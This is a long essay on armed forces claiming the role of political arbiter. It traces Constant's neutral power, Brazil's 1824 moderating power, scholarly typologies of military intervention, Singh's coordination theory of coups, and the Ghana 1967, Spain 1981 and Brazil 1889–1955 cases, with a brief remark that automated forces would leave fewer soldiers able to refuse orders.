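# Armed Forces as Self-Appointed Political Arbiters, and What Automation Would Remove

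## What it means for an army to act as a moderating power

In several countries the armed forces have claimed a right to settle political crises. The crisis may be a deadlock between a president and a congress, rival claims to the same office, or the election of a party that the officers distrust. Commanders then decide which side will have the troops, and that decision can end the dispute. Military arbitration means deciding a political or constitutional dispute in this way, by granting or withholding armed support. Some armies also claim guardianship, a standing duty to protect a regime, a doctrine or a crown against elected governments as well as foreign enemies. Armies in Brazil, Turkey and Thailand have played such roles. In Brazil the role is known by an older name, the moderating power, which comes from a constitutional theory written for kings and refers to an authority that stands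 above the other branches of government and settles conflicts between them.

### Constant's neutral power

Benjamin Constant (1767–1830), a Swiss-born liberal who made his political career in France, had seen the country governed by a king, a revolutionary convention, a five-man Directory and an emperor. In *Principes de politique* (1815) he compared the executive, the legislature and the courts to three springs in one mechanism, which work together but sometimes collide and jam. Some force then has to put them back in place. He argued that this force must be neutral and stand outside all three, because any branch that held it would use it to destroy the others. He gave this neutral power to the king, and separated it from the active power of the ministers, who run the government and answer for it.

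Constant took England as his model. If the ministers become dangerous, the king dismisses them. If the elected chamber becomes dangerous, he vetoes its bills or dissolves it. He can change the balance of the hereditary chamber by creating new peers, and he can soften a harsh sentence with a pardon. But he cannot act in the place of any of these bodies. He can make proposals only through ministers, and his orders take effect only with a minister's signature. In his *Cours de politique constitutionnelle*, Constant compared this arrangement to a court, with the king separating the branches of the state as judges separate citizens whose interests clash.

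Much of Constant's argument concerns what happens to people who lose power. A dismissed minister, or a deputy whose chamber is dissolved, goes home as an ordinary citizen. Constant thought a constitution was badly flawed if it left powerful men only a choice between their power and the scaffold, because they would then defend their office to save their lives. His example was the *balìa* of Florence, an emergency council that could remove anyone from office, but only by condemning them, imprisoning them and taking their property. Constant wrote that the right to remove a government was left to whoever seized it. He wanted a power that could remove people from office without violence.

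Constant argued that a hereditary monarch suits the moderating role because he has nothing to win. He can never return to the common condition, so he has no career to protect and no rival to beat. An elected head of state has campaigned for the post and stands too close to his own ministers to judge them. This view of kings is optimistic, as Constant half admitted when he added that men do not always follow their real interest. He also made a concession that matters for what came later. If an assembly refuses to pass any law, the government has no right to dissolve it, and the constitution offers no other way out, he warned, the deadlock will be resolved by force.

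### Brazil's emperor and Caneca's objection

In 1823, a year after Brazil became independent, its first emperor, Pedro I, dissolved the assembly that was writing a constitution. He issued one himself in March 1824. The *Constituição Politica* (1824) put Constant's doctrine into law by making the moderating power a fourth branch of government. Article 98 calls this power the key to the whole political organisation and delegates it to the emperor alone, so that he can constantly watch over the independence, balance and harmony of the other powers. Article 99 makes his person inviolable and sacred and frees him from all responsibility. Article 100 gives him his titles, including "Perpetual Defender of Brazil".

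Article 101 lists nine uses of the power. The emperor could name senators, call extra sessions of the assembly, approve its laws, confirm or suspend the resolutions of provincial councils, suspend magistrates, pardon convicts, grant amnesties, and freely appoint and dismiss ministers. He could also dissolve the Chamber of Deputies if "the salvation of the State" required it, but he had to call a new one at once. Before most of these acts he had to consult a Council of State, whose members he appointed for life, though he could dismiss ministers without consulting anyone.

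Article 102 then makes the same emperor head of the executive. He exercises that power through his ministers, and it includes appointing and removing the commanders of the army and navy. According to *Poder Moderador e Forças Armadas* (Continentino and Figueiredo, 2026), Constant had ruled out giving the monarch both the moderating and the executive power. In his scheme the executive belonged to the ministers, and a king who held both powers would turn a constitutional monarchy into a despotic one.

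Frei Caneca, a Carmelite friar from Pernambuco and one of the strongest critics of Pedro's centralised rule, made the objection within the year. As Continentino and Figueiredo report, he called the moderating power "the master key of the oppression of the Brazilian nation" and the tightest garrotte on the liberty of peoples. He argued that a man who could intervene in every other branch would have almost absolute power, and would hold it without any democratic title, because the people had neither elected him nor approved the document that granted it. Soldiers shot Caneca in January 1825, after the government put down a north-eastern revolt he had supported.

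The friar's view became standard among radical liberals, but Lynch (2024), in *A chave de toda a organização política*, thinks it too simple. The British, Swedish, French, Dutch and Norwegian monarchs of the time held much the same rights under the heading of executive power, and the Brazilian list follows Constant's fairly closely. Constant also accepted a king who was nominally head of the executive, as in the French Charter of 1814, provided that ministers did the daily work. Lynch finds the real departure in Article 98, which calls the moderating power itself the "key" to political organisation, whereas Constant had used that term for the *distinction* between the neutral and the executive power.

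That seems right, and much of Caneca's complaint still holds. The legal powers were ordinary for a monarchy, but the separation meant to make them safe depended on the self-restraint of the man who held them.

### When soldiers claim the role

Army officers deposed the second emperor, Pedro II, in 1889, and the written moderating power ended with the monarchy. Lynch notes that judges and soldiers both took up the idea under the republic. *Political Order in Changing Societies* (Huntington, 1968) quotes one of those soldiers, Benjamin Constant Botelho de Magalhães, a military intellectual of 1889 who happened to share the theorist's name. He defended "the undeniable right of the armed forces to depose the legitimate powers" whenever the military judged it necessary for the good of the country.

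Brazil's emperor held the moderating power under Article 98 of the 1824 constitution. According to Continentino and Figueiredo, the only other constitution to contain such a power was Portugal's of 1826, and Pedro I issued both. No army can therefore point to a clause that appoints it as moderator. Officers cite other clauses instead. Brazil's 1946 constitution told the armed forces to guarantee "the constitutional powers, and law and order", and Article 142 of the 1988 constitution uses similar words. Peruvian officers relied on a similar provision when they barred a popular party from office. Huntington reads such texts as partly recognizing the guardian role. But an instruction to protect the constitutional powers gives little guidance when two of those powers are in conflict, which is when an arbiter would be needed.

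Constant said the neutral power must never belong to one of the branches it moderates, but an army is part of the executive. Its commanders owe their posts to a president or a monarch, and it has budgets, promotions and reputations to protect. When an army removes a government, it is removing the head of the branch to which it is subordinate.

An army's weapons also change the act of dismissal. Constant's king could dismiss ministers without harming them because everyone accepted the procedure of a signed letter and a new cabinet. Officers have no such procedure, so they have to use force or threaten it, and afterwards they have something to fear. Huntington observed that once an army has blocked a group from power, its officers become "deathly fearful" of what that group would do to them in office, so they have to keep blocking it. The arbiter itself is then caught in the trap of power or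 the scaffold.

The army also decides when a crisis has begun. The emperor too judged for himself when the state needed saving, but he had to hear his councillors before dissolving the chamber and call a new election straight after. An army has no comparable procedure to follow. Huntington cites an Argentine general who held that soldiers should step in for "great disasters" and leave the small ones alone, but who gave no test for telling them apart. Huntington also compares guardian armies to the United States Supreme Court, since both veto acts that stray from the essentials of the system, and he finds military equivalents of judicial activism and restraint. The comparison is too generous to the army, because a court waits until somebody brings a case and then gives reasons for its decision.

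The guardians can reply with an argument that Constant supplied. If the constitution offers no peaceful way out of a deadlock, force will settle it anyway, and a disciplined army that intends to return to barracks may be the least bad force available. The political scientist Alfred Stepan found a version of this in Brazil before 1964, a "moderating pattern" in which civilians themselves called in the army.

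### How scholars sort such armies

Huntington explained guardianship by a country's stage of social change. In his account, officers tend to be reformers where a small oligarchy rules, and they help the middle class enter politics. Once the urban poor begin to vote in large numbers, the same officer corps turns conservative and tries to keep the lower class out. Officers who act as guardians see themselves as purifiers who step in only to clear up corruption or stalemate and then hand power back.

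An army acts as a moderating power through what Huntington called the veto coup, for which he found two usual triggers. One is an election that a party the army opposes has won or is about to win. In March 1962, followers of the exiled Juan Perón took 35 per cent of the vote in Argentina and ten of fourteen governorships, and the army removed President Arturo Frondizi and cancelled the results. The other is a government already in office that turns to radical policies or courts groups the army wants to keep out of power, as in Brazil in 1964. Figures that Huntington took from Martin Needler fit this account. The share of Latin American coups that fell in the year before a scheduled election or the four months after one rose from 12 per cent between 1935 and 1944 to 56 per cent between 1955 and 1964. The timing shows that elections mattered to the plotters, but not that class was the reason.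 Huntington noted that in Turkey in 1960 the voters whom the army checked were largely conservative peasants.

Eric Nordlinger's *Soldiers in Politics* (1977) classifies officers who intervene in politics by how much of the government they take over. *Moderators* hold a veto but leave civilians in office, as Argentina's army did for a few years after 1962. Arturo Illia, a centrist, won the presidency with 26 per cent of the vote in an election that effectively shut the Peronists out, and the army let him govern but remained ready to intervene again. *Guardians* take over the government themselves for a few years to put things right and restore the old order. Burma's General Ne Win did so in 1958, then held elections in 1960 and returned power to the prime minister he had replaced. *Rulers* stay in power and aim to remake the country. Ne Win became one in 1962, when he seized power again,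 jailed that prime minister and kept control of the government. Nordlinger's "guardian" is narrower than guardianship in the general sense, which covers any army that claims a standing duty to protect the regime, whether or not it governs.

The Burmese case suggests how easily one type can turn into another. Luckham (1971), in *A Comparative Typology of Civil-Military Relations*, had already pointed out another weakness of this kind of scale, which is that armies can play very similar parts in politics while intervening to quite different degrees. His examples included Haiti, Paraguay and the Dominican Republic. Luckham looked at the boundary between the army and the society around it. In his guardian states, such as Egypt and Pakistan, the army keeps that boundary fairly intact and acts as a body with its own discipline. In praetorian states, a term that recalls the guards who made and unmade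 Roman emperors, the boundary has broken down and the army is much less cohesive, as in Syria and Paraguay. The distinction matters for arbitration because an army that has split into factions cannot give a single decision.

### Coup, self-coup, memorandum, contested command

A coup is an illegal attempt by people inside the state, usually soldiers, to seize executive power. According to Huntington, it differs from a revolution in that few people take part, they use little violence, and they already hold positions of power in the system. By Needler's count, though, the share of Latin American coups that were essentially bloodless fell from 81 per cent in 1935 to 1944 to 33 per cent in 1955 to 1964.

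In a self-coup, a leader already in office uses unlawful means to stay there or to escape legal limits. Alberto Fujimori, the elected president of Peru, closed congress in April 1992 with the army's backing. The danger in such cases is that soldiers will obey, and their refusal may save the constitution.

A memorandum is a public or private ultimatum that officers use to change a government's conduct or bring it down without sending troops to take over. Turkish commanders issued the best-known one in March 1971, and the prime minister resigned.

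Command is contested when two or more people or bodies claim the right to give the armed forces their orders. After Côte d'Ivoire's 2010 presidential election, Laurent Gbagbo and Alassane Ouattara both took the oath of office. In such cases, a soldier's duty to obey his lawful superiors does not settle whose orders he should follow, because the dispute is over who those superiors are.

The outcome in all these situations has so far depended on people who could refuse an order, stall, or take the other side. Automated forces would have far fewer such people, because machines would carry out orders that once needed the cooperation of many soldiers. It is unclear whether anyone could then still arbitrate, and who would decide which claimant's orders the machines carry out.

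## How officers settle whom the troops obey

When command is contested, an army's officers settle the matter among themselves, usually within hours or days, and many decide by guessing what the others will do. Brian Taylor, in *Politics and the Russian Army*, reserves the term "military arbitration" for such disputes, like the one in Ecuador in February 1997, when three politicians claimed the presidency at once. He distinguishes this from intervention, where soldiers themselves start the attempt to change the leadership. But once rival orders reach an officer who had no part in a plot, he faces much the same choice in either case.

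### From rival orders to one chain of command

Naunihal Singh, a political scientist at the US Naval War College, has studied how officers make that choice. Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and on a dataset of 471 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2000.

Few officers know of a plot beforehand. The rest learn of it from a telephone call, a radio bulletin or an order from someone who may not have the authority to give it. The plotters may then order a commander to stay in barracks while the government orders him to stop them.

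So he calls other commanders, asks what they have heard and tries to learn what they intend. Sometimes this happens in person, as in Brasília in 2022, when Brazil's service chiefs learned each other's positions at meetings with the president. The answers tend to be guarded, since an officer who declares too early for the losing side may lose his career or his life. Waiting is risky too. The economist Gordon Tullock, whose argument Taylor summarises, reasoned that the winners will punish neutrality, so an officer should work out who will win and join them early enough to earn a reward.

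Meanwhile, each side tries to end the doubt in its own favour, which Singh calls "making a fact". Mitchell Sutton (2016) explains in a review of *Seizing Power* that the plotters bluff senior officers into believing that most of the army has already joined them. Undecided officers then join what they think is the winning side, which makes the plotters' claim true. Those left on the other side usually surrender or flee, and the army has one chain of command again.

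### A commander's arithmetic

Singh describes a coup as a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). His formal model is the battle of the sexes, a game in which a couple would rather spend the evening together than apart, but each prefers a different outing. Officers in a coup may likewise want different rulers but still prefer to end up on the same side.

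A small calculation, with invented numbers and simpler than Singh's model, shows how much this can matter. Sides A and B both claim command. A commander gains W if he joins the side that wins and loses L if he joins the side that loses. He also likes side A better, and standing with it is worth b to him whatever happens. Let q be the chance, as he sees it, that A will win. Joining A is then worth qW − (1 − q)L + b, and joining B is worth (1 − q)W − qL. He does at least as well with A when

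$$q \ge \frac{1}{2} - \frac{b}{2(W+L)}$$

Suppose the reward for picking the winner (W) is 1, the penalty for backing the loser (L) is 9, as heavy as it often is in a coup, and the officer's preference for A (b) is worth 2. He then joins A only if he puts its chances above 40 per cent. At 35 per cent he joins B, although he would rather see A in power. If A were certain to lose, he would join it only if b were at least 10.

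A colleague who prefers B just as strongly has a threshold of 0.6. The two men therefore take different sides only when they put A's chances between 40 and 60 per cent. If an army has ten commanders, five of each kind, and all ten think the contest is even, five will side with A and five with B. A report that raises everyone's estimate of A's chances to 65 per cent brings all ten to A, and one that lowers it to 35 per cent brings all ten to B, even though no commander has changed his mind about who ought to govern.

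The formula cannot predict a real coup, because nobody can measure W, L or b. It allows an officer only two choices, although many stall, and it assumes that his own troops will follow him. It also treats q as fixed, although a commander with an armoured division changes the odds by moving it, and each person's choice affects the odds more when fewer people are choosing. If b reflects only the officer's preference about who governs afterwards, and his own choice hardly affects that, b drops out of the calculation and the threshold returns to one half.

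### Rank and success since 1950

Good Authority reports that, by Singh's count, 80 per cent of countries in sub-Saharan Africa had at least one coup attempt between 1950 and 2000, as did 67 per cent of those in Latin America and half of those in Asia. Of the 471 attempts he studied, 238, or about half, succeeded.

Singh sorted the attempts by the plotters' place in the hierarchy. Those at the top were usually generals. Those in the middle were majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels, who command the fighting units, and those at the bottom ranged from captains down to enlisted men. Plotters from the middle and bottom together made 197 of the attempts. Danny Orbach (2017) reports in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* that Singh found the chance of success rose with the rank of the ringleaders.

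In *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021) also found a wide gap in success rates, across 477 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017, but they divided plotters by political position instead of rank. "Elite officers", who already belonged to the leadership, for instance as defence ministers, chiefs of staff or members of a junta, succeeded in 76.4 per cent of their attempts. All the others, whom they call combat officers, succeeded in 29 per cent. Egypt's Gamal Abdel Nasser led a combat officers' coup as a colonel in 1952 and an elite officers' coup in 1954, when he sat on the ruling junta and pushed aside General Naguib.

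Singh attributes senior plotters' advantage to their influence over what other officers believe. A general can call meetings, telephone fellow generals and speak for the army in a way that a captain cannot. Sutton objects that higher rank may simply bring more force. The objection has some merit, but if direct control of troops were all that counted, the colonels who lead the fighting units should do very well. Singh also cites statistics showing that coups succeed more often where earlier ones have succeeded, and reasons that officers who remember a success expect another. Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, doubts that the past matters so much, because officers can blame earlier failures on incompetent plotters and judge a respected new leader afresh.

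The Soviet coup of August 1991 is better evidence against the view that force decides coups. It failed within days even though top military leaders supported it. In Orbach's summary of Singh's account, Boris Yeltsin's camp persuaded the public and the army that the plotters were feeble old men whose units were deserting them. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey, and called off the assault on the Russian parliament at the last moment. Their doubt may have been well founded, since soldiers can be unwilling to fire on fellow citizens whatever they expect other units to do.

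### Ghana, April 1967

Singh's most detailed evidence comes from seven coup attempts in Ghana between 1967 and 1981. Army and police officers had overthrown President Kwame Nkrumah in February 1966 and governed through a National Liberation Council. On 17 April 1967 Lieutenant Samuel Arthur led about 120 men from the garrison at Ho into the capital, Accra, to overthrow the council. They seized the radio station, announced that they had taken power, and killed General Emmanuel Kotoka, one of the leaders of the 1966 coup. In an account reproduced in ModernGhana's *Aftermath of the February 24, 1966 Coup*, Nkrumah wrote that Kotoka surrendered at his headquarters without a struggle, but Nkrumah had reason to belittle a man who had helped depose him.

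Arthur was a lieutenant with only 120 men, too few to defeat an army. According to Rabinowitz, Singh thinks that Arthur's group came close to succeeding because its control of the news created a "fog of coup", which discouraged senior officers from opposing it. A general listening to the radio could not tell how many other units supported the group. If he attacked, he might face a few dozen men or half the army.

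The attempt collapsed when middle-ranking officers loyal to the government confronted and arrested the plotters. Rabinowitz finds it odd that Singh uses the case to support his theory, since loyalty seems to have mattered more than messaging. Her objection is good, but it applies more to how the attempt ended than to how it began. The broadcast held back officers with far larger forces for a time, but it did not win them over, and this kind of bluff works only until someone checks it.

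Low rank does not always rule an officer out either. In June 1979 soldiers freed Flight Lieutenant Jerry Rawlings, who had been in prison since a failed coup attempt a few weeks earlier, and together they overthrew General Fred Akuffo's military government.

### Grievances, popular support and force

Older explanations of coups, many of which Taylor lists, start from officers' grievances, such as budget cuts, threats to their posts or a government they despise. These accounts are better at explaining why officers plot than which side wins, and even the evidence about motives is hard to trust. In Democracy Paradox's interview *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Singh described officers who told him convincingly that they had acted because an elected leader was becoming less democratic. He then learned that they had begun plotting years earlier, in quite different circumstances.

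Most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said that self-interest and responsibility for their soldiers made them back the side likelier to win, Orbach reports. They said their own political beliefs had little to do with the choice, which contradicts other scholars' view of a coup as a kind of violent election that the more popular side wins. Polls of civilians also seem to be a poor guide. The reviewer in Good Authority once argued that a coup in Lesotho was unlikely because a large majority there rejected military rule, but after an exchange with Singh she conceded that such polls do not predict how people will receive a coup.

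Orbach, a historian of failed coups, thinks Singh goes too far in dismissing belief. In July 1944 the German officers who tried to kill Hitler told their colleagues the whole army had joined them. Both the conspirators and their opponents assumed that soldiers would not follow anyone against Hitler while he lived, so the claim stopped persuading officers once news spread that he had survived. In February 1936 junior officers with more than a thousand soldiers occupied central Tokyo, and some undecided commanders began to lean their way. Then Emperor Hirohito ordered the army to put the revolt down and threatened to lead the Imperial Guard against it himself, after which no senior officer could back the rebels.

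These cases weaken the claim that ideology plays no part, but they fit a broader version of the coordination account. A Japanese general who privately doubted the emperor's judgement still knew that his colleagues would treat the emperor's word as final. Such shared beliefs help decide whose announcement can change everyone's expectations at once. They also limit what a broadcast can do. The plotters in Turkey in 2016 lost even though they held a major television station.

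The view that relative force decides a coup's outcome comes mainly from Edward Luttwak, whose handbook *Coup d'État* stresses secrecy, speed and tactical skill. But in the preface to the revised edition, he describes the coup as a form of politics in which guns are "an aid to persuasion". He adds that coups rarely succeed if the plotters use their guns much, and fail completely if civil war breaks out. His position on this is close to Singh's.

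### The fear of a split

Many officers would rather accept either ruler than a divided army. In the Democracy Paradox interview, Singh said that soldiers are "really afraid" of dragging their country into civil war or a long fight among themselves. He said the Spanish Civil War still worries them because it grew out of a coup in July 1936 that neither succeeded nor collapsed. Some officers, he said, backed the side that was starting to win, even though they preferred the other, because they thought stability mattered more than their own politics.

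A commander also has a more immediate reason for this fear, since resisting may mean ordering his soldiers to fire on men from the next barracks. Officers told Singh that they would not sacrifice their subordinates to a lost cause, and Rabinowitz uses this reluctance to explain why coups usually cause few casualties. In the earlier arithmetic, a battle between units harms winners and losers alike, and an officer can reduce the risk of one by joining the side that most other officers are joining.

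Sutton points out that Singh's theory depends on officers on both sides putting their fear of bloodshed above their own interests and beliefs. Interviews are weak evidence that they do, since "I wanted to avoid bloodshed" sounds better than "I wanted to be on the winning side". Officers' behavior under pressure is better evidence. Orbach notes that the Tokyo rebels of 1936 did not fight to the end, although they probably faced a firing squad.

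If officers want above all to stay together, they need a way to move at the same time, and private calls are a poor way to coordinate this. A commander who takes a call learns what one person thinks, but not what his colleagues have heard or whether they believed it. A broadcast gives everyone the same message at once and lets everyone know that the others have received it, which game theorists call common knowledge.

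Plotters should therefore spend little time on air defending their cause. According to Orbach's summary, Singh thinks they should insist that they have already won and that the important commanders support them. This claim is more convincing when a general makes it in person. In On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers' Handbook*, Singh explained that people believe a general who shows his face because they assume he would not take the risk unless he expected to succeed. Holding one station is now less useful than it was. Social media spread news quickly, but Singh said in the same interview that Twitter spreads it privately, so each reader is less sure what everyone else has seen.

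### Spain, 23 February 1981

In 1981 Spain's democratic constitution was barely two years old, and its officer corps had many grievances. The Basque separatist group ETA, which often targeted soldiers and police, had killed 92 people in 1980, and the governing party was falling apart. On the evening of 23 February Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero of the Civil Guard, a militarised police force, stormed the lower house of parliament and took the deputies and the cabinet hostage. In Valencia Lieutenant General Jaime Milans del Bosch, commander of one of Spain's military regions, sent armoured vehicles into the streets. General Alfonso Armada, a former head of the king's household staff, hoped to lead a new government.

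According to Ara's *The documents from February 23rd support the official version of the coup* (2026), all three claimed to act for the king. The claim was valuable because Juan Carlos I was the supreme commander of the armed forces, and the ministers who normally stood between him and the generals were hostages. The plotters also needed the other regional commanders. Roberto Muñoz Bolaños argues in *La V Región Militar durante el golpe de Estado del 23-F* that only their participation could convince the public and the captive deputies that the army was in control.

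According to palace testimony in the court file, published in Diario 16's *Sumario del 23-F* (1981), the king's staff made calls to find out what was happening, including one to General José Juste, who commanded the armoured division near Madrid. The king told Milans del Bosch that no coup could claim his support, because it was a coup against him. Tejero told a caller who ordered him to give up that he obeyed only Milans del Bosch, then hung up.

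Shortly after one in the morning, Juan Carlos appeared on television in military uniform and rejected the coup. Singh said in the On the Media interview that this broadcast defeated it. But the king told the writer José Luis de Vilallonga, in a conversation that Muñoz Bolaños quotes, that he had matters under control before he went on air, because he had already spoken to most of the regional commanders and had no reason to doubt them.

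Muñoz Bolaños concludes from the court file, which Tejero's lawyer gave him, that the senior generals were divided. Several wanted to join the coup but held back to avoid a clash with their comrades. In Zaragoza, Lieutenant General Antonio Elícegui wanted to support it but did not act because his colleagues could not agree on a common position. If Muñoz Bolaños is right, obedience to the king explains less than the official story suggests, and the generals' expectations about one another explain more. Even generals who did not love the constitution would hold back if they doubted that the rest of the army would rise with them, and the king's calls gave them reason to doubt it. In his broadcast, the king then made his position known to every colonel and sergeant in the country, including those a rebellious general would have needed.

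The king had help from senior officials who worked through the night in contact with the palace. Belda Pérez-Pedrero (2012) draws attention to their role and argues that Spaniards have given the Crown almost all the credit for defusing the coup. Milans del Bosch withdrew his vehicles before dawn, and Tejero surrendered around midday. At his trial, Milans del Bosch testified that Armada had assured him the king knew of the plan. Ara's *Let me tell you* reports that the court did not believe this and that both generals eventually received 30-year sentences.

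In February 2026 the Spanish government declassified 153 documents on the coup. El País (2026) reported that they strengthen the evidence for the king's part in its failure. Spain in English's *Declassified documents in Spain lift shadow over former king Juan Carlos* (2026) reports that in them the conspirators blamed their defeat on their own mistake of "letting the Bourbon go free". Tejero's men had seized the whole government, but nobody had cut the king's telephone lines or kept a television crew out of his palace.

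## Brazil, 1889 to 1964: civilians call in the army

Brazil's officers deposed their emperor in 1889, and many of them came to believe that his right to settle political disputes had passed to the army. Spain's generals in 1981 still had a king who could settle such disputes.

### "Within the limits of the law"

The legal side of this claim began with a dispute over discipline in 1886, when the imperial government punished two officers, Colonel Cunha Matos and Lieutenant Colonel Sena Madureira, for publicly answering criticism from members of parliament without their superiors' permission. Their defenders argued that the ban on speaking out rested only on War Ministry notices, which lacked the force of law. The highest military court agreed. In his 1946 lecture *As fôrças armadas na Constituição*, Seabra Fagundes says this dispute gave rise to the principle that a soldier owes obedience only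 within the limits of the law.

Marshal Deodoro da Fonseca, who led the protesting officers, became head of the republic in 1889. His finance minister, the lawyer Rui Barbosa, wrote nearly all of the 1891 constitution, according to Baleeiro's *Constituições Brasileiras* (2012). Article 14 made the army and navy permanent national institutions, responsible for defending the country abroad and maintaining the laws at home. It declared them "essentially obedient, within the limits of the law," to their superiors and obliged them to uphold the constitutional institutions.

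The 1824 constitution had required obedience without that qualification, and Seabra Fagundes found nothing like it in the constitutions of France, Belgium, the United States or Argentina. The clause protects a soldier who refuses a criminal order, but it can also be read as inviting officers to decide whether a president is acting lawfully. Deodoro had reservations about the wording once he was giving the orders. More than twenty years later, the jurist Aurelino Leal found that neither the constitutional debates nor the courts had settled how far the duty to obey extended.

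According to *Justiça Militar e ordem republicana no Brasil* (2019), the armed forces became the "arbiter" of political conflict in the republic's first five years, but discipline weakened and officers split behind rival leaders. Deodoro dissolved Congress in November 1891 and resigned within three weeks, after part of the navy threatened to shell Rio de Janeiro. In 1910 Rui Barbosa campaigned for president against militarism, which he called government by the sword, and lost to Deodoro's nephew, Marshal Hermes da Fonseca. That decade he complained that the republic had betrayed the spirit of its constitution and swung between dictatorship and anarchy.

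The limit on obedience disappeared in 1937, when Getúlio Vargas made himself dictator with the army's support and issued a constitution that required soldiers to obey the president faithfully. Magalhães (2002), in *Civil-Military Relations in Brazil and the Coup of 1945*, reports that some officers resented this loss of legal autonomy. The 1946 constitution restored the old phrase.

Soldiers were among several claimants to the emperor's role. Lynch's *Entre o judiciarismo e o autoritarismo* describes a long contest in which liberals wanted the Supreme Court to inherit it, authoritarians preferred the president and the army, and moderates proposed a new council of state. The moderates had their best chance when an assembly wrote a constitution in 1933 and 1934, but the other two camps defeated their plan.

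Officers were also defending their political role in print. Magalhães read thirty articles on civilian authority that the military journal *A Defesa Nacional* published between 1942 and 1945. Several presented the armed forces as the "ultimate arbiter" of political conflicts, and some of their writers said that the emperor's moderating power now belonged to the army, as founder of the republic. The journal's writers still generally thought that civilians should govern. In ten articles, they argued that the military should stay out of politics altogether, but seven of those appeared in 1942 and 1943, before the crisis over Vargas's future.

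### Stepan's moderating pattern

Alfred Stepan's *The Military in Politics* (1971), the best-known book on the Brazilian army, is about this combination of a right to intervene and no right to rule. Stepan argued that a politically active army was normal in a country with weak institutions and strong political groups, because every group tried to win over officers. In theories based on Western Europe and the United States, such an army was a fault in the system.

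In Stepan's "moderating pattern", civilians repeatedly call on the army to restrain political conflict but deny it the right to direct political change. Officers may remove the head of the government but must then hand power to a different group of civilians. Stepan calls this an essentially conservative task of maintaining the system, in a passage quoted in *Relações civis-militares no Brasil* (Mello, 2020).

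In Stepan's model, officers disagree about politics but want to preserve the unity of their institution, so a plotter has to build a coalition among people with different loyalties. Civilian elites can make this much easier by approving of the intervention, or much harder by refusing. They are most likely to approve when they fear that the system may collapse, especially if groups previously excluded from politics are mobilising. Officers and civilian elites also agree that a short intervention is legitimate and long military rule is not. Stepan thought they learned these values through schools and political writing.

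The arrangement depends on officers believing that parliamentary government is legitimate and workable, and that they are less able to govern than civilians. They have no system to restore if they lose the first belief, and less reason to give up power if they lose the second.

Stepan also thought these informal rules kept Brazilian coups mild. Where such rules were missing, as in Nigeria and Indonesia, coups turned into bloody conflicts and the winners murdered the losers. Benjamin Constant had wanted a power that could dismiss rulers without threatening their lives, and for some years Brazil's army came close to being one. After the army removed Vargas in 1945, he went home to his ranch and won a Senate seat within weeks.

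To test the model, Stepan compared five episodes between 1945 and 1964. Domínguez Reyes (1975), in *Reseñas de libros*, describes Stepan's two main measures. The first was presidents' vote shares, which Stepan used to gauge how united civilians were. He expected officers to be more active under presidents with weak support. The highest and lowest vote shares fit this expectation. Eurico Dutra won 55 per cent in 1945 and served his full term, while Juscelino Kubitschek won 36 per cent in 1955 and faced an attempt to keep him from taking office. But the period had only four presidential elections, too few to establish a correlation. Domínguez Reyes adds that the franchise was restricted and that some people abstained in protest. Illiterate Brazilians, about half of all adults in 1950, could not vote.

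For his second measure, Stepan read editorials in nine newspapers from the weeks before each intervention. Before the successful coups, nearly all of them condemned the government. Magalhães summarizes the result as showing that interventions succeeded when civilians were united behind them and failed when civilians were divided. Domínguez Reyes objects that these papers were conservative and represented the oligarchy, so they show little about what workers wanted. The objection limits the finding to elite opinion, where Stepan thought approval mattered. Officers who read the same editorial attacks every morning may also have guessed that their colleagues had read them too and that a coup would find support. Stepan did not separate this effect from approval.

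### Vargas falls twice

By 1945 Brazilian troops had fought fascism in Italy while Vargas ruled as a dictator at home. He promised a presidential election for December, but on 10 October he changed the electoral rules, and many suspected that he meant to stay. The opposition and the press wanted the army to guarantee the vote, though Magalhães notes that they did not openly ask it to remove him. Vargas still had wide support, and people held more rallies to keep him in office than to restore democracy.

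The war minister, General Góes Monteiro, sounded out senior officers until he was sure of their support. On 29 October, after Vargas appointed his brother police chief of the capital, General Dutra, a presidential candidate, brought Vargas an ultimatum to withdraw the appointment or be deposed. Vargas refused, but troops had already cut off the palace, and the army did not split. The head of the Supreme Court governed until Dutra, who won the December election, took office.

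Magalhães argues that the officers acted in the national interest, since the army already had a large budget and great prestige. Much of his evidence comes from the plotters' own recollections, in which they also say they feared Vargas would use organised labour against the army, as Juan Perón seemed to be doing in Argentina. Góes Monteiro later insisted that the army command, not the civilian opposition, had removed Vargas. His claim fits an army that saw itself as a guardian better than one answering a civilian call.

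Vargas returned as an elected president in 1951. In August 1954 a gunman tried to kill Carlos Lacerda, a journalist who had been campaigning against Vargas, and killed an air force major instead. Investigators traced the attack to the head of Vargas's bodyguard. Lacerda and his party, the conservative National Democratic Union (UDN), demanded that Vargas resign. Air force officers and admirals joined them, followed by a group of army generals, and the war minister could no longer promise that the army would defend the government. Vargas agreed to take leave, learned that the generals would not let him return, and shot himself on 24 August. Crowds attacked opposition newspapers. His vice-president, João Café Filho, took over as the constitution required and gave Vargas's opponents important posts.

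### November 1955: a coup for the election winner

The opposition also lost the next election, on 3 October 1955. Kubitschek won the presidency with the support of Vargas's old allies, and João Goulart, Vargas's former labour minister, won the vice-presidency. The UDN argued that Kubitschek needed an absolute majority, which the constitution did not require, and that votes from supporters of the banned Communist Party should not count. Lacerda openly called for a military solution.

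Some officers agreed with him, but the plan lacked a clear legal basis for a new government. Officers who removed a president could hand power to his legal successor, but if they annulled an election, a mixed government of civilians and soldiers would have to rule, and many officers doubted that they had any right to form one. Stepan considers this weakness one of the main reasons the plan failed. General Humberto Castello Branco had argued against it in September, in a speech at the Higher War College, the armed forces' school for senior officers and civilian officials. He asked whether the armed forces had the political ability to solve the nation's problems, and predicted that a military regime would "come in by force, stay by force and leave by force".

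On 1 November Colonel Jurandir Mamede attacked the election result in a speech at a general's funeral. The war minister, General Henrique Teixeira Lott, wanted to punish him for breaking discipline. Mamede worked at the Higher War College, which answered to the president, so Lott needed the consent of President Café Filho. Café Filho then fell ill with heart trouble, and Carlos Luz, the speaker of the Chamber of Deputies and an opponent of Kubitschek, became acting president. On 10 November Luz refused to let Lott punish Mamede, and Lott resigned.

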